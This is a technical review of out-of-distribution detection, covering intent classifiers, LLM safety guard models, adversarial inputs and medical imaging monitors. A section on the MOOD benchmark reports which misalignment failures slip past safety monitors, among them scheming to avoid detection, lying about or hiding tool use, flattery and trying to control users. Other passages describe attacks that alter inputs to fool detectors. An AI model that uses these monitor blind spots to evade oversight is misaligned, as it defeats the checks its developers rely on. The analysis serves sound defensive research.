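The chitchat results are good evidence that training on outliers near the boundary can also teach a model to reject inputs farther away. The generator used only supported requests, yet training on its sentences reduced FPR95 on chitchat from 52.3% to 7.7%. The same training made almost no difference on the held-out intents, which are much closer to the supported ones. The paper doesn't make clear whether its FPR95 measures accepted out-of-domain requests or rejected supported ones. AUROC avoids this ambiguity and shows the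 same pattern, rising from 88.4% to 98.5% on chitchat but only from 72.7% to 73.8% on held-out intents.

The poor result on held-out intents may be partly due to the Bixby classifier's labels, which were 67 broad domains rather than individual intents. A classifier can recognise that a message concerns the calendar, for example, without learning which calendar functions exist. Li and colleagues' network confused dogs with cats for a similar reason.

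Simpler methods achieved some of the same gains. Outliers made by replacing words at random, each with a probability of one half, reduced FPR95 on chitchat to 19.2%. On OSQ, a detector called ODIN, which rescales an ordinary classifier's logits and slightly perturbs its features, had an FPR95 of 26.0% without any outliers, only one point worse than training on generated requests.

Using unlabelled requests directly as outliers was risky because many of them were supported. On the held-out Bixby intents, doing so lowered AUROC to 33.7%, meaning the detector tended to rate unsupported requests as more familiar than supported ones. The unlabelled requests were more useful for training the generator, which could learn new phrases from them without treating every request as an outlier.

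A developer can also mix features instead of words. If a classifier represents "What is my balance?" and "I lost my card" as two lists of numbers, their average lies between the two intents and needn't correspond to any real sentence. Because these averages always fall between known requests, they can't cover the outer edge of the data. Another option is to collect a few real out-of-domain requests and search a larger body of text for similar sentences. This produces fluent examples, but only of the kinds the developer has already found.

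### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *OodGAN*, Marek, Auvray and colleagues (2021) state almost exactly the claim this report examines. They credit Zheng and colleagues with demonstrating that training on examples just outside the in-domain data "should be sufficient to handle most of the OOD requests during runtime". The chitchat result supports the claim, but the result on held-out intents does not.

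Marek and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the earlier results. They found no public code, so they wrote their own version from the description, and its FPR95 on OSQ was 36.5% instead of the earlier 25.0%. They blame the autoencoder, which reconstructed only 0.37% of the words correctly. A generator that relies on such a decoder can't produce useful sentences.

Marek and colleagues' own method, *OodGAN*, uses no autoencoder and generates sentences one word at a time. The generator receives one reward if the discriminator classifies a finished sentence as a real request and another if a classifier's prediction of the sentence's intent is uncertain. When they added the two rewards, the generator sometimes produced the same sentence repeatedly, so they alternated between the rewards instead.

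They report the percentage of supported requests that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of out-of-domain ones. On ROSTD, a dataset of requests about alarms, reminders and the weather, training on generated sentences reduced this percentage from 8.1% to 2.6%. On OSQ it fell only from 28.1% to 26.1%. The out-of-domain requests in ROSTD have no phrasing in common with the supported ones, while those in OSQ often do. So in both papers, outliers generated near the data helped much more with distant requests than with close ones.

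The paper reports a 28% relative improvement on OSQ, but that is relative to the failed reproduction. The relative improvement over an ordinary classifier is about 7%. Both papers' classifiers also predate the use of large language models for this task, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well a current assistant would do.

### Pseudo-outliers that carry a supported intent

Some sentences from *OodGAN* meant nearly the same as requests in the training data. Training the classifier to be unsure about these sentences would make it less reliable on supported requests, so Marek and colleagues filtered out duplicates and sentences too similar to real ones.

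Such filtering is hard to get right. The paper's generated examples include "Do I need to pack to Galway this umbrella", which most people would probably understand as a question about the weather, a topic the assistant supports. A classifier may be unsure about the sentence only because it is garbled, so low confidence doesn't show that the request is out-of-domain.

A possible remedy is to use soft labels, which give each generated sentence a target that reflects how likely it is to carry a supported intent, rather than treating it as entirely out-of-domain. Suppose the classifier has a reject class, and the ten training requests most similar to the umbrella sentence include eight about the weather and two about reminders. If the developer reserves 40% of the target for supported intents, the sentence gets 60% for the reject class, 32% for weather and 8% for reminders. Zhang and colleagues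 used soft labels for blended images, but they could set the labels from the known proportions of each blend, whereas the developer has to estimate the percentages for a generated sentence.

The estimate can be wrong for unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, which are the cases that matter most. For example, "Turn on the Bluetooth please" is worded much like "Turn on the lights please", so a soft label based on similar requests would move it towards a supported intent. Soft labels help prevent false alarms on supported requests, but they may also train the classifier to accept the most similar unsupported ones.

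### How detection changes with the number of auxiliary texts

The number of auxiliary outliers also matters, and *AP-OOD* (2026) varies it. Its main experiments use a language model trained to summarise BBC news. Such a model has been known to summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

The detector uses the model's token embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words or word parts of a text. Averaging the embeddings can hide what is unusual about a text. For example, suppose every ordinary text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an unusual text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses averages can't tell them apart.

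*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives more weight to tokens that match a learned direction. With the direction (1, 1), the two ordinary tokens score 2 and −2. Softmax weights of 98% and 2% then give a pooled score of about 1.9. Both unusual tokens score 0, so their pooled score is 0, and the detector can tell the two texts apart.

Even without auxiliary outliers, this change gave an average FPR95 of 4.7% over four test sets, compared with 39.7% for a Mahalanobis detector that used plain averages. Training with 10,000 pieces of web text as outliers reduced it to 0.1%. Most of this further improvement came on other news articles, the test texts most similar to the training data. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, FPR95 fell from 12.9% to less than 0.1%. On Reddit posts and summaries of casual chats, the detector missed almost nothing even before it was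 trained with outliers.

The detector performed better with more outliers and could work with very few. For Reddit posts and chats, eight were enough for nearly perfect detection. But these were easy tests, and web text is a broad pool rather than a set of boundary outliers.

The results varied more for an English-to-French translation model. The table shows the FPR95 of a detector that uses the embeddings of the English input, without outliers and with 100,000 outlier sentences from another web collection.

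| Test text | No outliers | 100,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Koran | 91.1 | 11.6 |
| Law | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Medicine | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Film subtitles | 66.4 | 29.3 |
| News discussion, development set | 87.9 | 49.0 |
| News discussion, test set | 89.1 | 49.5 |
| News articles | 95.1 | 63.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 49.4 |

Auxiliary outliers reduced the average error by about a third but made the detector miss more medical and legal text. It then missed 95.9% of legal text, slightly more than if it had rejected inputs at random. *AP-OOD* notes that the choice of auxiliary data shapes the boundary, which may not suit the OOD inputs the detector receives in use. Using many outliers doesn't make up for a poor match with those inputs.

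### Two different edges for safety monitors

Developers also use monitors to check language models for harmful behaviour. A monitor processes a model's inputs and outputs and flags conversations that seem unsafe for the developer to block or review. Many monitors are guard models, classifiers trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

A guard model learns the edge between safe and unsafe conversations. An OOD detector estimates the edge of the training distribution, which is a different boundary:

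| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | an ordinary question with a helpful answer | a harmless conversation in a new language |
| **Unsafe** | a familiar kind of harmful answer | a new kind of deception |

The guard model separates the rows of this table, and the OOD detector separates the columns. Unsafe training examples belong to the guard model's training distribution, even if they are only slightly worse than safe ones, so they are not auxiliary outliers in the sense used so far. Adding borderline harmful answers can help the guard model distinguish safe from unsafe answers without teaching it anything about conversations unlike its training data.

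Testing a monitor on unfamiliar failures is difficult because existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets that may already include those failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues dealt with this by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset. They took prompts from a public safety dataset, used a language model to write replies with different degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to score the replies for harm. This gave 85,164 labelled conversations, from which they excluded seven kinds of failure to use as tests. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

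The base models had seen some of these behaviours during their original training on general text. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training, so excluding the failures from that later training reasonably imitates an unforeseen problem. They also used a language model to search the training set for the excluded failures. It usually flagged less than 1% of the conversations it checked, and most of those were false positives.

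### Adding detectors to a guard model

Feng and colleagues tested four types of OOD detector, none of which trained on outliers:

- An ensemble of five guard models, which takes the highest of their five scores. The idea is that the models will disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
- A language model trained to predict the text of safe conversations. The score is its perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder to predict.
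- The Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's features in the guard model and those of safe training conversations.
- A language model trained to follow instructions, which receives a prompt asking how certain it is that the conversation meets a set of rules.

Except for the ensemble, they combined each detector's score with the guard model's:

S_combined = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

A larger λ gives the detector more influence. The chosen value was the largest that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the held-out failures didn't affect the choice.

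The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor catches, at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. All monitors are based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. In the last column, the guard model has no detector, but it was also trained on the other six kinds of failure.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Guard model, six other failures |
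|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, which trick a model into giving harmful help | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 30.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools from the user | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 40.7 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
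| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 51.8 |

In the paper's main result, adding the perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model already caught 91%. On the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. The improvement in the paper's average also varied between models. It was 7.5 points for Qwen2.5 32B but only 0.4 for Gemma 2 27B.

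The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members mostly made the same mistakes. Asking an instruction-following model how certain it was worked poorly on its own, but combining this with the guard model raised the paper's average to 41%.

Allowing more false alarms raised recall, as adding detectors did. When Feng and colleagues raised the false-alarm limit from 1% to 2%, the guard model's average recall rose from 39% to 44%. Adding the Mahalanobis detector at the 2% limit raised it to 56%, so the detector was more useful when the developer could tolerate more false alarms.

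In the tests of scheming, flattery and control, the prompts came from the same source as the guard model's training prompts, and only the replies were of a new kind. The model's average recall was 57% on these three failures and 12% on the other four, where the prompts were unfamiliar too, although it caught more jailbreaks, which were among those four, than scheming conversations. OOD detectors usually show the opposite pattern and do worst on inputs close to the training data. A guard model has to recognise harm, and what it has learned about harm is more likely to apply to conversations like those in its training data.

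Deception about tools was hard to catch partly because so little of the text was unusual. The perplexity score is an average over all the tokens in a conversation. If 95 tokens score 2 and five very surprising ones score 10, the average is 2.4, which is lower than the average for a conversation in which every token is slightly unusual and scores 3. Perplexity may have helped more to detect flattery because flattery affects the wording of a whole reply. *AP-OOD*'s attention pooling addresses a similar weakness, but Feng and colleagues did not test it.

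The last column shows that training on more kinds of unsafe conversation raised average recall more than adding detectors did. Some of this improvement came from similarity between the tests. For example, adding only hidden tool use to the training data raised recall for lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The variety of the training data also seems to matter. The guard model trained on six other failures caught 81.6% of scheming conversations, while six guard models that each trained on a single additional failure caught 58.4%, counting every conversation that at least one of them caught. But training on the other failures hardly helped with insecure code, so a developer can't rely on variety alone.

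### False alarms on harmless text

Feng and colleagues measured how often the monitors would flag harmless but unfamiliar conversations by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4%.

The same Mahalanobis monitor flagged almost every harmless conversation in a new language but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. The insecure code probably had features too close to those of safe conversations, even though the behaviour was new.

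MOOD doesn't test whether boundary outliers are enough, because none of its detectors were trained on them. It does show that a score that increases with distance can still miss most examples of an unfamiliar failure. Training on boundary outliers might help if it taught the guard model new features, such as whether a tool's result matches what the assistant tells the user. A direct test would be to generate conversations just outside the restricted training set, train a monitor to reject them, and measure its recall on the seven held-out failures.

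Developers can reduce false alarms by adding harmless examples to the data that define what is familiar. Including 20 Swahili conversations when fitting the Mahalanobis detector lowered its false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. But none of the unsafe test sets was in Swahili. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, it may also stop flagging harmful conversations in that language, and the guard model has no Swahili examples to help it recognise them.

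## What "most" means for a detector in use

Feng and colleagues' monitors caught many jailbreaks but almost no conversations containing insecure code. Whether such a monitor catches most unsafe conversations depends on how many of each kind it receives. Likewise, the claim that boundary outliers are enough to detect "most" OOD inputs can't be true or false until someone specifies the mix of inputs.

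### The mix of near and far inputs

Suppose a detector catches 98% of far OOD inputs and 60% of near ones. If a share s of the OOD inputs are far, the share it catches overall is

0.98s + 0.60(1 − s)

The detector catches 94.2% of out-of-distribution inputs if nine in ten are far from the training data, but 63.8% if only one in ten is. For it to catch 90% overall, at least 79% of them must be far.

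Published averages also depend on a mix of inputs, usually an arbitrary one. An average over six test sets weights each set equally, and a deployed system is unlikely to receive inputs in equal proportions.

The mix probably differs a lot between applications. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes diagnostic systems that often receive irrelevant images, and suggests that telling photographs of the back of the eye from other images may be fairly easy. Zheng and colleagues observed that most out-of-domain requests to voice and text assistants resemble supported ones. A detector with the catch rates above would look excellent in the first setting but mediocre in the second. Factories may differ again. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a dataset based on industrial object sorting as a realistic test, and concludes that existing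 detectors are not yet reliable enough for routine deployment.

Moving a system to a new site can also change the mix of familiar inputs. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, 48.4% of the training X-rays were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital where the system was deployed. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are right), fell from 0.831 to 0.653. If the 0.831 came from data with 48.4% abnormal X-rays, and the system was equally accurate on normal and abnormal ones, the new mix alone would have lowered the score to about 0.74. Under those assumptions, something else caused the rest of the drop. Many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which made up only 0.46% of the training examples.

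### How rare inputs produce false alarms

Catching most OOD inputs isn't enough if the alarms are nearly all false. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With the more favourable mix above, the results are:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 OOD inputs | 942 | 58 |
| 999,000 in-distribution inputs | 49,950 | 949,050 |

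Only 942 of the 50,892 alarms (1.9%) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct with the same 942 detections, the detector could wrongly flag only 942 in-distribution inputs, fewer than one in a thousand. FPR95 and AUROC don't reflect this problem, because neither depends on how rare OOD inputs are.

Harmless but unfamiliar inputs add to the false alarms. Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged 98.4% of Swahili inputs. If 10,000 of the million inputs were harmless conversations in a new language, and the monitor flagged them at the same rate, it would raise another 9,840 false alarms.

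Field data show the effect of rarity on a smaller scale. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a deployed model that outlines the liver in CT scans. Three readers looked for failures, meaning outlines that needed major corrections. They found 13 in 400 scans from the researchers' own database and five in 100 scans from an external one, which covered 69 sites in seven countries.

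The best detector measured the share of the liver's surface on which outlines drawn by five versions of the network agreed to within 2 mm. It caught all 18 failures, but it also flagged 12% of the good outlines in the first group and 23% in the second, which came from outside sites, even though the threshold was the same for both. Only about a fifth of the outlines it flagged were failures. With so few failures, the perfect catch rate is uncertain. A detector that catches 82% of failures in the long run would still have a small but realistic chance of catching 18 out of 18.

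How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If an assistant only asks the user to rephrase a request, a false alarm wastes little time. If a radiologist has to redraw the outline of a liver after every alarm, a precision of one fifth wastes much more, though handling the alarms may still take less work than checking every scan.

### Inputs altered to look familiar

A count over randomly drawn OOD inputs also leaves out inputs designed to get past the detector. An attacker can make small changes to an OOD picture that raise its score enough for the detector to accept it, without changing what a person sees in it.

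Chen and colleagues measured the effect in their *ATOM* paper, assuming the attacker knows everything about the detector. The table shows the average FPR95. In the last column, the attacker combines small pixel changes with damage such as blur or fog.

| In-distribution data | Detector | Unaltered | Small changes | Small changes and damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
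| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.7 | 20.6 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.3 | 38.7 | 93.4 |

Training ATOM on outliers with small changes added defends it well against the same kind of change. This defence transfers only partly to the combined attack, and it barely helps against that attack on CIFAR-100.

An attacker can also make a detector reject normal inputs, which could cause a car to ignore a real stop sign. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) allowed changes to both normal and OOD pictures, with each pixel changing by at most 1/255 of its range. Under this attack, the best earlier detector for CIFAR-10 accepted 99.0% of OOD pictures, up from 4.2%. Training on altered examples of both kinds, combined with ODIN, reduced this to 41.6%. On traffic signs, the same kind of training kept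 the rate under attack to 0.7%.

A detector can reject one picture and accept a nearly identical one, as with the noise images that Hein and colleagues altered. An attacker can also choose the mix of OOD inputs. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, outlier exposure misses under 4% of OOD inputs if none are altered to fool it, but about 52% if half are.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Some researchers think OOD inputs are the wrong thing to count. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor is meant to stop a model's wrong answers before they cause harm. OOD detection does this only to the extent that models are right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones.

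The match can fail in two ways. A model may give the right answer on an OOD input, and then rejecting the input makes the system less available for no benefit. Or the model may give the wrong answer on an in-distribution input, which even a perfect OOD detector would accept. The missed fractures are probably of the second kind, since fractures were in the training data.

Guérin and colleagues also point out that the edge of the in-distribution data is often a matter of opinion, using brightness as an example. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they multiplied the brightness by two, three and four. It is unclear at which of these levels the pictures become OOD. If doubling the brightness makes them OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects all the doubled-brightness pictures, and about 80% of those rejections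 discard a correct answer.

They therefore propose judging a monitor by whether it rejects the inputs a particular model gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope". Unlike the OOD label, this label is easy to compute on any labelled test set, because it only requires comparing the model's answers with the true ones.

To see how much the choice matters, they paired each of three in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three pictures altered to fool the classifier. They ran every pairing on two network architectures, for 54 tests in total. They then used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted the errors it would stop.

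Even with new classes, where every OOD input is an error, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%. The rest were errors on in-distribution pictures. The share was lower for the other two groups, where many rejections also discarded correct answers.

The 93% also depends on the mix of familiar and OOD inputs, and it probably makes OOD detection look too good. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar pictures. If the test also contains 10,000 pictures of new classes, the classifier gets all of those wrong, so a perfect OOD detector stops 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. In the stream of a million inputs with 1,000 OOD ones, the same classifier makes about 63,000 errors on familiar inputs, and a perfect OOD detector stops only 1.6% of all errors. If the classifier were wrong on only one familiar input in a thousand, the detector would stop about half.

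Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on the 54 tests, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall within boxes drawn around the training features, was clearly the best at catching errors but not at catching OOD inputs. They gave the other monitors the thresholds with the best F1 scores, so the ranking might differ with thresholds fixed in advance.

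By the same argument, if a monitor should flag a classifier's errors, the training pictures that the classifier gets wrong shouldn't define what is normal. One classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Leaving such pictures out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reach a similar view of how to test detectors. They recommend a measure that takes the classifier's accuracy into account. It is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one of four inputs. If that input has the lowest confidence, the error rates for accepting one, two, three and four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, and the average is 6%. If it has the highest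 confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is 52%. A classifier that makes no errors scores zero, however poor its confidence ranking is.

Jaeger and colleagues then compared scores from several research fields on new classes, damaged images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. The ordinary softmax confidence did best overall, although researchers have presented many newer methods as improvements on it. It didn't do well on the liver scans of Bennett and colleagues, though, where it caught 54% of the failures in the first group and 40% in the second.

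There are also reasons to keep the OOD label. A list of errors applies to one model and goes out of date when the developer retrains that model. Bennett and colleagues note that finding failures by hand is slow, especially when they are rare, and that each update may require repeating the search. A model may also be right on an unfamiliar input by luck, which is a poor reason to trust it on the next one.

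The two targets differ most clearly on pictures altered to fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues found that outlier exposure flagged only 12% of such CIFAR-10 pictures. They consider this correct, because an altered cat is still a cat and therefore in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues count the same kind of picture as OOD. Under either definition, if the classifier labels the cat a truck, the user needs the monitor to catch the error.

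### Whether detectors measure unfamiliarity at all

Li and colleagues accept that detecting OOD inputs can be a sensible goal, but argue that the usual scores don't measure the probability that an input came from another distribution. Logit-based scores measure doubt about which known class applies, and scores based on distances between features measure whether the classifier represents an input in an unusual way.

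Bayes' rule gives that probability. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, and p_out and p_in are the densities of OOD and in-distribution inputs, the odds that an input x is OOD are

[π / (1 − π)] · [p_out(x) / p_in(x)]

The first factor caused the false alarms in the earlier example. When one input in 1,000 is OOD, x must be 999 times as probable under p_out as under p_in for the odds to be even. Computing the second factor requires p_out, which depends on inputs nobody has seen yet.

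The best OOD score depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which can't be learned from even a perfect model of the training data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with in-distribution inputs from N(0,1) and OOD inputs from N(2,1). The detector computes each input's density under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and treats low density as a sign that the input is OOD. Centring this Gaussian correctly at 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving it far to the left makes it fit the training data badly but raises AUROC to 92.1%, because larger inputs then always count as more anomalous. If the OOD inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, the same shift would reduce AUROC to 7.9%.

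Other kinds of uncertainty have the same weakness. Bayesian methods and ensembles can estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters, which shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited in-distribution data, this uncertainty would disappear even though the model could still receive OOD inputs.

A classifier can also have good reason to be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 60%.

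To estimate how much any better score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD pictures, information that a real detector lacks. The classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%. A non-linear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible. A detector with a shortfall of this size could still catch most OOD inputs.

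Some of their other evidence looks different if the detector is meant to catch the classifier's errors. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, logit-based scores accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same three labels, so the model may well have been right on many of these pairs. Flagging a photograph with several objects is a mistake for an OOD detector, but it may be useful if the classifier is likely to give a wrong answer. This may partly explain why softmax confidence did so well in Jaeger and colleagues' tests.

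The objection also applies to boundary outliers, in a modified form. A detector trained on them compares two distributions, so it comes closer to answering the right question than one trained on in-distribution data alone. But the second distribution is made up of the training outliers, which lie in a thin region that may contain few of the inputs met in use. Li and colleagues consider an "anything else" class the most natural remedy if its examples represent future OOD inputs. They doubt that this condition is realistic for self-driving cars, where each unfamiliar input differs from the last.

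### OOD detection as one layer

A detector with these limits can still be useful alongside other safeguards, as it was when Feng and colleagues added OOD detectors to their guard models.

An OOD detector can also protect another safeguard. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, a framework for models that classify microscope slides of lung tissue. TRUECAM uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible diagnoses with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. The guarantee assumes that new slides resemble the calibration slides, so it may not hold for slides from other tissues or scanners. TRUECAM therefore screens out OOD slides.

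On a constructed mix of slides, its best score had an AUROC of 96.0% and caught 91.9% of the OOD slides at a threshold where 90% of alarms were correct. In a clinic, the share of correct alarms would depend on how rare OOD slides are. At the same threshold, it would fall to 47% if OOD slides were ten times rarer relative to familiar slides than in the test, and to 8% if they were a hundred times rarer.

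A second check on the flagged inputs can improve precision. In the stream of a million inputs, suppose a slower check clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones. About 2,500 false alarms and 895 real ones remain, so precision rises from 1.9% to 26%. The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If it uses the same features, it may confirm most of the false alarms. In either case, it can't recover the 58 OOD inputs that the detector accepted, because it only sees flagged inputs.
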